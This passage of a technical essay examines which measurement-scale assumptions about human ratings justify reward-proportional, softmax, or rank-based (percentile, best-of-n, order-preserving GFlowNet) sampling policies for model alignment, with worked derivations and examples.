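This argument works only if the scale has equal steps as well as a zero. Squaring the ratings keeps zero in place and preserves their order, but it changes the policy. On a form numbered 0 to 4, the step from "never show" to "poor" would have to be as large as the step from "poor" to "fair". That is doubtful if raters use the bottom box for both useless and dangerous answers.

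A form with only two boxes avoids the difficulty, because it has only one step. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, asked people whether images matched their descriptions, and recorded 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad". They trained a network to predict these labels with the smallest squared error. If a share q of raters would call an image good, a prediction r has the expected error

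q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²,

which is smallest at r = q. So the ideal prediction is the image's approval rate. A weight of 0.8 is then twice a weight of 0.4 in a plain sense: twice as many people would approve of the image. (In practice the match is only approximate, since Lee and colleagues also trained the network on a second task that uses exponentials of its scores.)

They used the predictions as weights in training the image generator. Their main objective is to maximise the average of r(x) log p(x) over images x from the original generator, where p is the new generator. With p0 for the original generator and m for the average of r, this is

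Σ p0(x)r(x) log p(x) = m Σ π(x) log p(x), where π(x) = p0(x)r(x)/m.

The sum on the right is a constant minus the KL divergence from π to p, so it is highest when p equals π. This optimum is the reward-proportional policy, although Lee and colleagues don't call it that and don't use a GFlowNet.

Lee and colleagues also add a second term, with weight b, that keeps the generator close to its earlier training data. The best p is then proportional to p0(x)r(x) + b·p1(x), where p1 is the distribution of those data. If p1 were the same as p0, this would be p0(x)(r(x) + b), which is the same as adding b to every score. Images that everyone calls bad, which would have zero probability under the ratings alone, can therefore appear again. Lee and colleagues accepted this because the term made the images look more natural. In half of their comparisons with the original generator, at least seven of nine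 raters thought that the new images matched the descriptions better.

Other researchers have used this training method with changes. *Rewarded soups* (2023) rescales its scores, which come partly from models of human quality ratings, before using them as weights. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) generates 100 images for each description, keeps the 10 with the highest scores, and uses the scores as weights only among those 10, so much of the selection depends on rank alone.

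Averaging across raters can turn a zero into a positive weight, even when the zero is well defined. If four raters give an answer a 4 and one gives it a 0, its average is 3.2, so it is more likely to be sampled than an answer that all five rated 3. A geometric mean, which multiplies the five ratings and takes the fifth root, would keep the zero, but any single rater could then veto an answer by giving it a 0.

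The training method can also cause trouble when a rating is zero. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) defines a GFlowNet's reward as any non-negative number, including zero. But many GFlowNets learn by comparing logarithms of probabilities with logarithms of rewards, and zero has no finite logarithm, so programmers add a small constant. Li and colleagues avoided the problem in their discrete version by comparing the flows themselves.

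### Asking raters for ratios

Designers can also ask raters for ratios directly. In magnitude estimation, Stevens's method for measuring sensations, people choose their own numbers and try to make the ratios between them match what they perceive. Maddalena, Mizzaro and colleagues, in *On Crowdsourcing Relevance Magnitudes for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, had online workers judge how relevant documents were to a search. They instructed the workers to give a document half the previous document's score if it seemed half as relevant.

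This suits a reward-proportional policy well, because only each person's unit is arbitrary. One worker might give four documents 1, 2, 3 and 4 while another gives them 10, 20, 30 and 40. Maddalena and colleagues put such workers' scores on a common scale by dividing each worker's scores by their geometric mean and multiplying by the geometric mean for the whole topic. Each step multiplies all of a worker's scores for a set of documents by a single constant, so neither changes a policy based on one worker's scores.

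Zero is a problem for this technique too. The instructions ruled it out, and a geometric mean would not work with it. Some workers explained that they had instead given completely irrelevant documents an arbitrary, extremely small number. Each worker judged eight documents at a time, so changing one score from 1 to 0.0001 divides the geometric mean by the eighth root of 10,000, or about 3.2, and makes the worker's other seven adjusted scores about 3.2 times as high. The adjustment preserves the ratios within that worker's set, but the combined scores of several workers can shift.

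People may also be unable to judge such ratios reliably. Narens and Luce raise this doubt about Stevens's method, and *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (Checco and Demartini, 2016) similarly calls the method unintuitive for online raters.

### True ratios can still be too flat

Sampling in proportion to a score may produce a useless policy even when the score's ratios are meaningful, as a case without human raters shows. In *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets*, Zhang, Rainone and colleagues (2023) trained a GFlowNet to divide a program's operations among several processors. They scored each schedule by its speedup, which is the total running time of all the operations divided by the estimated time the schedule takes. Ratios of speedups are not arbitrary, since a schedule with a speedup of 4 finishes in half the time of one with a speedup of 2. But when they set the reward equal to the speedup,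 they needed a "prohibitively large" number of samples to find fast schedules. They noted that slow schedules can greatly outnumber fast ones.

With four processors, the speedup in Zhang and colleagues' model lies between 1 and 4, so sampling in proportion to speedup makes the best schedule at most four times as likely as the worst. If one schedule in 10,000 has a speedup of 4 and the rest have a speedup of 1, the policy finds the fast one about once in 2,500 tries. They switched to a softmax policy. At τ = 0.25, it would give the fast schedule about 163,000 (e^12) times the weight of each slow one and pick it 94% of the time. Sampling in proportion to the tenth power of the speedup would pick it 99% of the time. That rule still depends only on the ratios between speedups, but it no longer uses the speedup itself as the weight.

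Raw scores can work when the reference policy is already good. *GFlowPO* (2026), a method for finding instructions that help a language model do a task, multiplies each instruction's reference probability by a score, which is the number of training examples the model gets right with that instruction plus a small constant. The count has a true zero and meaningful ratios. Because the reference probabilities come from a language model, far fewer candidates are likely to be useless than in a blind search.

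### What a designer would have to establish

To justify using human ratings as sampling weights, a designer would first need evidence that raters give a 0 to every answer they would never want shown, and to no others. The designer could check this by asking raters, for each answer, whether they would rather see it or see nothing.

The designer would also need evidence that raters can judge ratios. A coin toss gives "twice as good" a definite meaning. Suppose a rater can choose between an answer rated 2 for certain and a coin toss that gives either an answer rated 4 or no answer. If getting no answer is worth 0, the toss is worth ½ · 4 + ½ · 0 = 2, and the rater should find the two options equally good. But if the rater would gamble only with at least a two-thirds chance of the better answer, getting no answer must be worth −2 on the form's scale, since ⅔ · 4 + ⅓ · (−2) = 2. Measured from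 −2, the two answers are worth 6 and 4, so the better one should be 1.5 times as likely as the other instead of twice as likely.

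## The view that ratings carry differences and should be exponentiated

A rater may be able to say that one answer is two equal steps better than another without being able to say that it is twice as good. On this view, ratings form an interval scale, and the natural choice is the softmax policy, whose odds depend only on rating differences. One argument for softmax is based on the policy's goal, and another on the ratings' scale type.

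### What the softmax policy maximises

Developers want high ratings, but they don't want the model to stray far from the reference policy, which already behaves acceptably in most respects. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, give the usual compromise, which is to choose the policy that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y)s(y) − τ D(π‖p0).

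Their scores come from people's choices between answers instead of from ratings, but the mathematics works for any score. They state without proof that the best policy is p0·exp(s/τ), normalised. To prove it, call this policy π*, so that

π*(y) = p0(y) exp(s(y)/τ)/Z, where Z = Σ p0(y) exp(s(y)/τ).

Taking logarithms and solving for the rating gives

s(y) = τ log(π*(y)/p0(y)) + τ log Z.

Now substitute this for s(y) in J. The term τ log Z is the same for every answer and the probabilities sum to one, so it comes out of the sum. The p0 terms cancel, leaving

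J(π) = τ log Z − τ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y)) = τ log Z − τ D(π‖π*).

Only the divergence depends on π. It is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so J is highest only at π*.

With three equally likely answers rated 2, 4 and 5 and τ = 1, the softmax policy has an average rating of 4.64 and a divergence of 0.38, so J is 4.25. J is 4.03 for the reward-proportional policy, 3.90 for always giving the top answer, and 3.67 for staying with the reference policy.

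Adding a constant to every rating for one prompt doesn't change which policy is best under the objective, because it raises the average rating by the same amount for every policy.

For two answers to the same prompt, subtracting the equation for s(y′) from the one for s(y) removes τ log Z:

s(y) − s(y′) = τ [log(π*(y)/p0(y)) − log(π*(y′)/p0(y′))].

This is useful because Z is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for a language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the training methods that Calandriello and colleagues compare, relies on it to train a policy without first learning a separate reward. Someone who knew p0, π* and τ could also use the equation to work out every difference between ratings, but not the ratings themselves.

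This argument is weaker than it looks, because the exponential comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence, and a different penalty gives a different policy. Replace τD(π‖p0) with

(τ/2) Σ (π(y) − p0(y))²/p0(y),

which also grows as the two policies move apart. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain, so s(y) − τ(π(y)/p0(y) − 1) has to be the same number for every answer. Averaging it under p0 shows that this number is the mean rating m. The best policy is then

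π(y) = p0(y)(1 + (s(y) − m)/τ),

provided that no probability comes out negative. At τ = m this is p0(y)s(y)/m, the reward-proportional policy. Both policies therefore maximise the average rating minus a penalty, and a designer who prefers softmax on these grounds still has to explain why KL is the right penalty.

### Luce's functional equation

The measurement argument doesn't need an objective. It goes back to Stevens's experiments, in which people matched sensations across senses, for instance by adjusting a light until it seemed as intense as a sound. The settings usually followed a power function of the physical intensities, and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce suspected that the scale types alone might explain why. Physicists had long excluded relationships that change with the choice of scale, a practice that grew into dimensional analysis (Narens and Mausfeld, 1992). In *On the possible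 psychophysical laws* (1959), Luce asked which continuous laws can connect two variables if every admissible recoding of the first must produce an admissible recoding of the second.

Here the first variable is the rating, on an interval scale, and the second is the sampling weight. A policy stays the same only if all its weights change by one common factor, so the weights have to form a ratio scale. The question is which continuous weight functions w satisfy

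w(as + b) = K(a,b) · w(s)

for every rating s, every positive a and every b. The factor K may depend on the recoding but not on the rating.

Start with shifts, by setting a = 1. If w were zero at any rating, shifting would make it zero at all of them, so a usable w is positive everywhere. Putting s = 0 gives K(1,b) = w(b)/w(0). Write g(s) for w(s)/w(0), and the equation becomes

g(s + b) = g(s) · g(b).

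Let L = log g, so that L(s + b) = L(s) + L(b). Adding 1 to itself n times gives L(n) = nL(1), and dividing 1 into n equal parts gives L(1/n) = L(1)/n. So L(s) = cs for every fraction s, with c = L(1), and because w is continuous the same holds for every real number. Shifts therefore force

w(s) = C·exp(cs).

If only the unit changes, b = 0 and the equation requires exp(cas) = K(a,0)·exp(cs) for every s. Setting s = 0 gives K(a,0) = 1, so exp(c(a − 1)s) must equal 1 for every s. If a ≠ 1, then c = 0, so every answer has the same weight and the policy is the reference policy. Therefore, no fixed weight function that depends on interval ratings can turn them into ratio-scale weights.

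The exponential comes closest. If a recoding turns s into as + b while τ stays fixed, the new weight is

exp((as + b)/τ) = exp(b/τ) · [exp(s/τ)]^a.

The new weight is the old weight raised to a power and multiplied by a constant, and these are the rescalings that a log-interval scale allows. Falmagne and Narens (1983) point out in *Scales and Meaningfulness of Quantitative Laws* that, conversely, taking logarithms turns any log-interval scale into an interval scale.

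A log-interval scale doesn't fix the sampling odds, though, because it allows the weights to be raised to a power, which changes the odds, as the earlier example of doubled ratings showed. If the ratings are multiplied by a, replacing τ with aτ restores the original odds.

Luce and Narens (1983) give the example of momentum, which is mass times velocity. Raising all the products to the same positive power would represent their order equally well. Physicists fix the exponent by convention, and a designer who fixes τ for a given rating form does much the same.

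Luce's 1959 table covers nine pairs of scale types. Three of them give the second variable an interval scale, which cannot describe sampling weights because adding a constant to every weight changes the policy. The other six are as follows, in the notation used here.

| Scale of the ratings | Ratio-scale weights | Log-interval weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | C·s^α | C·s^α or C·exp(c·s^α) |
| Interval | only a constant | C·exp(cs) |
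| Log-interval | only a constant | C·s^α |

The middle row agrees with the derivation. The top row applies if ratings have a true zero, as some people believe. It permits the reward-proportional policy, which has α = 1, but it equally permits every other exponent. *On the possible scientific laws* later extended such results to more combinations of scale types.

An interval scale leaves fewer possible laws than a ratio scale because it allows more rescalings, and a law has to hold under all of them. Luce (1996), in *The Ongoing Dialog between Empirical Science and Measurement Theory*, says that many social scientists expect the reverse, since interval data are easier to collect than ratio data.

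### Rozeboom's objection

Rozeboom (1962), in *The untenability of Luce's principle*, rejected the condition that produces the table because rescaling one variable doesn't require rescaling another. If a law is y = u(x) and someone rescales x as x′ = ax + b, the law becomes y = u((x′ − b)/a), a different formula that gives the same y.

Radioactive decay shows how much the condition would rule out. After a time t, the amount of carbon-14 left in a sample is

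N(t) = N(0) · exp(−t/T),

where T is about 8,267 years. Elapsed time and amount are both measured on ratio scales, for which Luce's table allows only power functions, and yet the decay is exponential.

Luce replied in the same issue of the journal. He conceded that the condition is not a general principle, but maintained that any law outside the short list must contain "dimensional parameters", with a stated rule for how they change when the units change. T is one of these. If time is measured in days, T becomes about 3.02 million, and the ratio t/T stays the same, so the prediction does too. Someone who kept T at 8,267 while counting in days would expect half the carbon-14 to disappear in under 16 years, when it takes about 5,730.

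In 1996, Luce recalled having more or less admitted that "there was something wrong with my interpretation" of the 1959 result, though the mathematics was correct. The line of research continued after the dispute. Falmagne and Doble (2016), in *Meaningfulness as a 'Principle of Theory Construction'*, redefine the invariance condition and combine it with fairly weak additional assumptions to derive exact laws. One of these is Beer's law, under which light fades exponentially as it passes through an absorbing substance. An exponential law can therefore be legitimate, provided its parameter has a unit.

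### Temperature has a unit

In the softmax policy, τ takes the place of T. The ratio s/τ must be a pure number, so τ has to be measured in rating points. The objective J requires the same unit, because it subtracts τ times a KL divergence, which has no unit, from an average rating, which is in points. So τ is the number of rating points a designer will give up to reduce the divergence by 1.

Suppose a team uses τ = 1 on a 1–5 form and then switches to a 0–100 form, where the old grades become 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Each old point is now worth 25 new ones, so τ should become 25. If the team leaves it at 1, a lead of one old grade multiplies the odds by e^25, or about 72 billion, instead of 2.72. A temperature is therefore only interpretable alongside the rating scale. For example, the β of 15 in *FlowRL* does not show how selective that method is unless the reader also knows how far apart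 its rewards are.

Falmagne and Narens build this point into their definition of a law, which they treat as a family of formulas, one for each choice of scales. They observe that scientists often quote laws without naming the scales, which is usually harmless. In Coulomb's law, for example, which gives the electric force between two charges, a change of units alters only the constant in front. For a softmax policy, the family consists of exp(s/τ) on the original form and exp(s′/(aτ)) on a form whose ratings are s′ = as + b. All the formulas give the same policy, so the family is meaningful even though exp(s) with a fixed temperature is not.

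Dimensional parameters help other policies too, however. Let z be the rating that stands for "worthless", and sample in proportion to s − z. If z is recoded along with the ratings, the new weight is

(as + b) − (az + b) = a(s − z),

and the policy doesn't change. In fact any weight function g((s − z)/u) survives every affine recoding if z moves like a rating and u like a difference between ratings. Once parameters of this sort are allowed, Luce's argument no longer rules out any shape.

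The derivation from shifts shows that the exponential is the only continuous shape that needs no zero. To find the shapes that need no unit, let x = s − z and require w(ax) = K(a)·w(x) for positive x. Writing x as e^t turns multiplication into a shift, so the earlier argument applies and gives the power rules w(x) = C·x^α, which include the reward-proportional policy. Every other shape needs both a zero and a unit.

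Softmax has the advantage if a designer finds it easier to choose a unit than a zero. It may be easier, because setting the zero means deciding which answers the raters consider worthless, whereas τ can be adjusted by looking at how selective the resulting policy is. But τ still has to suit the task, since a policy can be unaffected by renumbering the form and still be useless. In the earlier example, a prompt has a million equally likely answers, of which ten have the top grade and the rest have the bottom one, four points lower. The softmax policy gives an excellent answer about once in 1,800 tries at τ = 1, and 99% of the time at τ = 0.25.

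### Changing the numbers and changing the answers

Luce eventually decided that the 1959 argument had had "a certain tautological quality". In dimensional analysis, multiplying by a constant could mean changing the unit, which affects only the numbers, or changing the stimuli, such as making every sound ten times as intense. A version from 1990 was explicitly about stimuli. Suppose a person matches a sound to a light. Luce assumed that if the sound's intensity is multiplied by any factor, the match can be preserved by multiplying the light's intensity by some factor, and that the same two factors work for every matched pair. Power functions follow from this assumption, but an experiment could now show it to be false.

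The case for softmax has the same ambiguity, because a shift of one in every rating can mean that the boxes were renumbered or that the answers changed in quality. It is hard to dispute that a policy should stay the same when boxes numbered 1 to 5 are renumbered 0 to 4, since the raters ticked the same boxes. But softmax also keeps the odds between two answers the same when both answers get better by one grade, and that needs a separate argument. If the bottom grade is for dangerous answers and the next one is for useless but harmless ones, a designer might want the odds between those two grades to be far longer than the odds between the top two.

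That designer can accept that ratings form an interval scale. The first requirement leads to the second only if the weight function depends only on the ratings. If the function also uses a reference point, such as the rating below which answers are unsafe, and that point moves whenever the form is renumbered, the policy can satisfy the first requirement without the second. The argument for softmax is therefore strongest when nobody knows where such a point lies.

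### Several raters

Most systems average several people's ratings before they compute a policy. Luce's 1996 review reports theorems by Aczél and Roberts about when merged ratings are meaningful. The theorems cover merging rules that treat all raters alike and return the shared rating when everyone agrees.

Suppose first that all raters use points of the same size but each sets their own zero, so some are harsher than others. Then only the arithmetic mean makes comparisons of merged ratings, or of differences between them, meaningful. The mean suits the softmax policy because if one of n raters takes a point off every answer, each average falls by 1/n and the odds stay the same. This holds only if all the raters have rated the same answers.

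The averaging has to come before the exponential. For two raters,

exp((s₁ + s₂)/(2τ)) = √(exp(s₁/τ) · exp(s₂/τ)),

so averaging ratings amounts to taking the geometric mean of the weights. A designer who instead computed a weight for each rater and took the arithmetic mean would give generous raters more influence, since adding a point to all of one person's ratings multiplies all of that person's weights by e^(1/τ).

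If raters also differ in the size of their points, no rule of this kind works, even for deciding which answer has the higher merged rating. Suppose one rater gives answers A and B a 4 and a 2, and another gives them a 2 and a 3. A has the higher average, 3 to 2.5. If the second rater's points were a third as large, the same opinions would be a 6 and a 9, and B would have the higher average, 5.5 to 5. The theorem doesn't rule out dividing each person's ratings by the spread of those ratings, because this also uses the ratings of other answers. But it assumes that everyone sees equally large differences in quality, which isn't true of a rater who finds all the answers much alike.

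When each rater uses an interval scale with its own zero and unit, no merging rule that respects unanimity can make a ratio statement such as "A's merged rating is twice B's" meaningful. A policy that samples in proportion to average ratings needs such ratios to be meaningful.

### Equal steps

Equally spaced numbers on a rating form need not represent equal steps in quality, though everything so far has assumed that they do. Suppose the five ratings correspond to underlying qualities of 1, 3, 4, 4.5 and 5. At τ = 1, a softmax policy based on the printed numbers multiplies the odds by 2.72 for both the step from 1 to 2 and the step from 4 to 5. A policy based on the underlying quality would multiply them by 7.39 for the first step and 1.65 for the second. Changing τ can't correct this, because it multiplies both log-odds by the same factor and so leaves them equal, when the first should be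 four times the second.

The assumption is testable, and the test asks less of raters than a test for ratios would. A rater can choose between an answer rated 3 for certain and a coin toss between a 1 and a 5. If the steps are equal, the toss is worth ½ · 1 + ½ · 5 = 3 and the rater should be indifferent. With the uneven steps above, the certain answer would be worth 4 and the toss still 3. Neither option involves getting no answer at all, so nobody has to say what zero means. (A rater who simply dislikes gambling would also refuse the toss, so it would help to ask directly whether the two improvements seem equally large.)

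The objective J also depends on the steps between ratings being equal. Leaving the KL term aside, it gives the same value to a policy that always earns a 3 and one that earns a 1 half the time and a 5 the other half. Raters who thought the 1s were disastrous would not consider the two policies equally good.

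## The view that only the order of ratings should count

If nobody can show that the steps on a rating form are equal, only the order of the ratings may be meaningful. On this view, the policy must stay the same under every strictly increasing recoding, even one that turns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 into 1, 2, 3, 50, 51.

### Why the rating alone is not enough

No weight function w(s) meets this requirement except a constant one. Take two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, with ratings s and t, where s is lower. The odds between them are w(t)/w(s). Some increasing recoding turns s and t into any other two numbers in the same order, so this ratio must be the same number c for every such pair. Now apply it to ratings of 1, 2 and 3:

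w(3)/w(1) = [w(3)/w(2)] · [w(2)/w(1)] = c · c.

The left side is also c, so c = c², which gives c = 1. Every rating then has the same weight, so the policy is the reference policy.

Allowing zero weights does not solve the problem. If the lower of two ratings always had zero weight, a 2 would need a positive weight beside a 1 and zero weight beside a 3. The rule that always picks the top-rated answer meets this requirement only because each answer's weight depends on the other ratings. Any other policy that uses only the order must also base an answer's weight on its rank among the alternatives.

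### Order-preserving GFlowNets

When a GFlowNet samples in proportion to a power of the reward, the best exponent varies from task to task. Chen and Mauch (2023), in *Order-Preserving GFlowNets*, instead have the network learn its own reward from comparisons between pairs of candidates. If the better candidate has learned reward R and the worse one R′, the loss is −log(R/(R + R′)), which is small when R is much larger than R′. The original scores determine only which candidate is better, so the size of the gap between them doesn't affect the loss.

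Suppose the candidates, from worst to best, are x_0, x_1, …, x_n, with no ties, and that the network compares only neighbours. Suppose also that the learned rewards must lie between 1/γ and 1. Chen and Mauch prove that the loss is then smallest when

R(x_i) = γ^(i/n − 1).

A short argument shows why. Let q_i be the ratio of R(x_i) to R(x_{i−1}), so that the total loss is Σ log(1 + 1/q_i). For any two of these ratios, q and q′,

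(1 + 1/q)(1 + 1/q′) = 1 + 1/q + 1/q′ + 1/(qq′).

If the product qq′ is fixed, the right side is smallest when q = q′, so all n ratios should be equal. Larger ratios also reduce the loss, so the rewards should use the whole range from 1/γ to 1, which makes each ratio γ^(1/n).

The total loss is then n·log(1 + γ^(−1/n)). (Chen and Mauch print n·log(1 + 1/γ), apparently a slip.) The loss falls towards zero as γ grows, without reaching it. In practice nobody fixes γ, so training pushes it towards infinity. For the three answers A, B and C, γ = 100 gives probabilities of 0.9%, 9.0% and 90.1%, and γ = 10,000 gives 0.01%, 1.0% and 99.0%. Chen and Mauch count this growth as an advantage, because the sampler explores widely at first and concentrates on the best candidates later. It also makes the policy depend on when training stops.

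Tied candidates' learned rewards become equal only as γ goes to infinity. At a finite γ, if each real improvement multiplies the learned reward by a factor a, the proof gives each step between tied candidates a factor of (a − 1)/(a + 3), which is only ½ when a is 5. The rewards differ because the comparison with a worse neighbour raises the first of the tied candidates, and the comparison with a better neighbour lowers the last. This is a defect of comparing only neighbours on a five-point form, where most answers tie with many others.

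HyperGrid, a standard test for GFlowNets, shows what is gained by ignoring the scores. The sampler starts in one corner of a grid and moves until it decides to stop. Most places score R0, a constant that the experimenter chooses. Plateaus near the corners score R0 + 0.5, and small peaks on them score R0 + 2.5. Changing R0 therefore adds a constant to every score. By the definition of the 64 × 64 grid, 144 places are peaks, 880 are on the rest of the plateaus and 3,072 are elsewhere. A perfectly trained sampler that used the raw scores would stop on a peak with probability

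(360 + 144·R0)/(800 + 4,096·R0),

which is 45% at R0 = 0, 31% at R0 = 0.1 and 10% at R0 = 1. A low R0 has a drawback of its own, since a sampler that gains almost nothing from the low ground may never cross it to find the distant peaks.

Chen and Mauch tried six values of R0 from 0 to 1, on grids with two, three and four dimensions. The ordinary sampler's performance depended on R0. The order-preserving sampler, whose comparisons R0 cannot affect, did better at almost every value. It found more of the peaks while visiting fewer places, and a larger share of its later samples were peaks. The test measures only how well a sampler finds the best places, so it does not show how often a policy should choose the second-best.

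The order-preserving method was also compared with different exponents on the task of finding neural network designs that classify images accurately. Accuracies are often close together, so proportional sampling barely separates the designs. One with 94% accuracy has only 1.04 times the weight of one with 90%. Raising accuracy to the 16th power makes this ratio about 2, and raising it to the 128th makes it about 260. Of the exponents 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, those from 8 to 32 worked best, but the order-preserving method beat them all, especially early in the search. To save computation, the search used accuracy after 12 rounds of training as a stand-in for accuracy after 200. Relying on order makes sense here because the early scores may rank the designs well even if the gaps between them later change.

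### Best-of-n

A much simpler rule draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest rating. Let u be an answer's percentile, and suppose there are so many different answers that ties and the probability of any single answer don't matter. A random answer then has a percentile of at most u with probability u. The best of n answers has a percentile of at most u only if all n do, which has probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density n·u^(n−1), so

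π(y) = p0(y) · n · u(y)^(n−1).

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula. Best-of-n is therefore the power rule with exponent n − 1, applied to percentiles instead of ratings. With n = 2, it samples in proportion to the percentile. A percentile is a share of answers, so it has a real zero, and its ratios do not change under any increasing recoding of the ratings. The reward-proportional formula is therefore meaningful for ordinal ratings once percentiles replace them, although an answer with twice the percentile need not be twice as good.

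With ties, the result depends on how the percentile treats them. Suppose a share p of the reference policy's answers have a certain rating and a share F have a lower one. If best-of-two breaks ties at random, it returns an answer with that rating with probability

(F + p)² − F² = 2p(F + p/2).

The weight is therefore proportional to F + p/2, a percentile in which tied answers count as half. Balashankar and colleagues call this version the calibrated reward and prove that no strictly increasing recoding changes it. Counting tied answers in full gives different odds, even though the order of the ratings is the same. If half of the answers have a 4 and half a 5, counting ties in full gives percentiles of 0.5 and 1, so a 5 is twice as likely as a 4. Counting ties as half gives 0.25 and 0.75, so a 5 is three times as likely.

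Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. In the earlier example, where ten of a million equally likely answers are excellent, it would need about 69,000 draws to have an even chance of returning one of them.

### Exponentiating the percentile

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, apply the softmax rule to percentiles:

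π(y) = p0(y) · exp(u(y)/τ)/Z.

Here Z, which is normally out of reach for a language model, has an exact value. If ties don't matter, the percentile of a random answer from the reference policy is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so Z is the average of exp(u/τ) over that range:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/τ) du = τ(e^(1/τ) − 1).

If Z is known, a program can train on one scored answer at a time by moving τ·log(π(y)/p0(y)) towards u(y) − τ·log Z, whereas DPO trains on pairs. Estimating Z from raw scores would often require far too many samples. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a usable estimate at τ = 0.1 takes about e^100 (a 44-digit number) sampled answers per prompt.

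At τ = 0.1, Z is about 2,203. The target is positive only for percentiles above 0.77, so training pushes the probabilities of the top 23% of answers up and those of all the others down.

The program still has to estimate each percentile by sampling other answers to the same prompt. Matrenok and colleagues sampled between 1 and 20. With one sample, the estimate is 1 if the answer scores at least as high as the sampled one, and 0 otherwise, but this gave good results on one set of chat data. On programming problems with 20 samples, their model passed 32.7% of the test cases on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO. The scores came from a reward model or from running the code, so the experiments don't test how well percentiles suit human ratings.

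A five-point form also breaks the formula for Z, because its percentiles can take only a few values. If half of the answers have a 4 and half a 5, the percentiles are 0.5 and 1, and at τ = 0.1

Z = ½e^5 + ½e^10 ≈ 11,087.

If Z were 2,203 instead, the target probabilities would add up to about 5. For scores with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues recommend estimating how often each value occurs and computing Z as a sum like this one.

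They also compare different functions of the percentile u in the exponential. Using log u gives exp(log(u)/τ) = u^(1/τ), which is best-of-n with n = 1/τ + 1. For smooth, increasing functions with a finite value and a positive slope at u = 1, the KL divergence between the resulting policies goes to zero as τ shrinks, because almost all the probability moves to percentiles near 1, where each function is nearly a straight line.

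This holds only if τ is adjusted for the slope of that line. Near the top, u² rises twice as fast as u, so exp(u²/τ) behaves like exp(2u/τ), and the two policies match only if the one based on u² has twice the temperature. Choosing a function therefore amounts to choosing a temperature. Functions that are flat at the top don't converge with the others. Even where the ideal policies are almost the same, training may not reach them equally well. In early experiments, log u did slightly worse than u.

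### Win rates

Unlike the average rating, the average percentile is meaningful on an ordinal scale. With ties counted as half, an answer's percentile u is the chance that it beats a random answer from the reference policy. The average percentile under a policy is therefore its win rate against the reference, and computing it doesn't require equal steps between ratings. Replacing s with u in the earlier proof about the softmax policy shows that weighting by exp(u/τ) maximizes the win rate minus τ times the KL divergence. This is the best argument for exponentiating the percentile rather than, for example, squaring it.

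Balashankar and colleagues show how much the argument depends on how the answers are used. A service might draw four answers from the trained model and show the user only the best. An attacker might try a harmful request four times and use the worst. For each case they worked out which function of the percentile u, placed inside the exponential of the softmax rule, gives the best trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. For a single draw, u itself is best. For the best of four, e^(10u) is close to the best choice, and for the worst of four, −e^(−10u) is. Both put the answers in the same order as u does, and in the experiments they raised the corresponding win rates by up to 8% for summaries and up to 5% for harmlessness, compared with the best existing methods.

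The choice between win rates and average ratings can also decide which sampling method looks best. Earlier theoretical work found that best-of-n is not the best way to get a high average reward when the scores come from an imperfect reward model. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that a true numerical reward exists if people only compare answers. They instead measure success by win rate, and the reward model's error by how often it picks the wrong winner between two typical answers. By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

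The right n depends on the reward model's error. Best-of-n can make an answer n times as likely, so it can also make mistakes up to n times as common. If the model picks the wrong winner in 1% of ordinary comparisons, the guarantee for n = 50 allows errors in up to half of them. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that avoids this growth. It draws N answers and returns one at random from the best N/M. With enough draws, this amounts to sampling from the top 1/M of the reference policy's answers. M still needs tuning, but drawing more answers doesn't make the errors worse.

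### What the order leaves open

The rules so far all use only the order of the ratings, but their results differ widely. For an answer at a given percentile, the next table shows its probability under each rule divided by its probability under the reference policy, assuming no ties.

| Rule | u = 0.5 | u = 0.8 | u = 0.95 | u = 1 | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
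| Best-of-11 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 11.0 | 91.7% | 1.49 |
| exp(u/τ), τ = 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 90.0% | 1.30 |
| Random choice from the top tenth | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 95.0% | 2.30 |

Best-of-11 and the exponential rule give similar results, as the argument about small τ predicts. But even a complete ranking of the answers can't show whether best-of-2 or best-of-11 is right, because the order doesn't determine n, M, γ, or the function of the percentile. Someone who rejects the numbers on the form as arbitrary therefore has to get other numbers from elsewhere.

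A method that learns a reward from ordinal ratings has the same problem. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) ask people to give a robot's attempts labels such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". Their method, R4, takes one attempt from each category, ranks the three by the total reward a neural network predicts for them, and compares these ranks with the labels. Ordinary ranks jump when two attempts change places, so the network can't learn from small improvements. R4 therefore uses a smooth approximation to the ranks. Because only ranks enter the loss, raters can split or merge categories during training as their standards change.

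RbRL, an earlier method that also learns from ratings, sets numerical boundaries between the categories and pulls every attempt towards the middle of its category's range. Kharyal and colleagues prove that this can rule out the reward the rater has in mind. R4 cannot rule out that reward if the ratings contain no mistakes, because its solutions are exactly the rewards that put the categories in the right order. In a user study with two robotic tasks, R4 outperformed RbRL despite large differences between participants. Participants reported that giving the ratings took little mental effort.

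The proof also shows that the labels don't determine the spacing between rewards. Total rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for bad, neutral and good attempts fit the labels perfectly, and so do 1, 2 and 100. Suppose the robot can either make a neutral attempt for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of a bad or a good one. The first set of rewards makes the two options equally attractive, while the second makes the gamble worth 50.5 against 2. A softmax policy would also behave very differently with the two sets. The spacing in R4 comes from the network and its training, since the raters never gave any.

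### Dependence on the other answers

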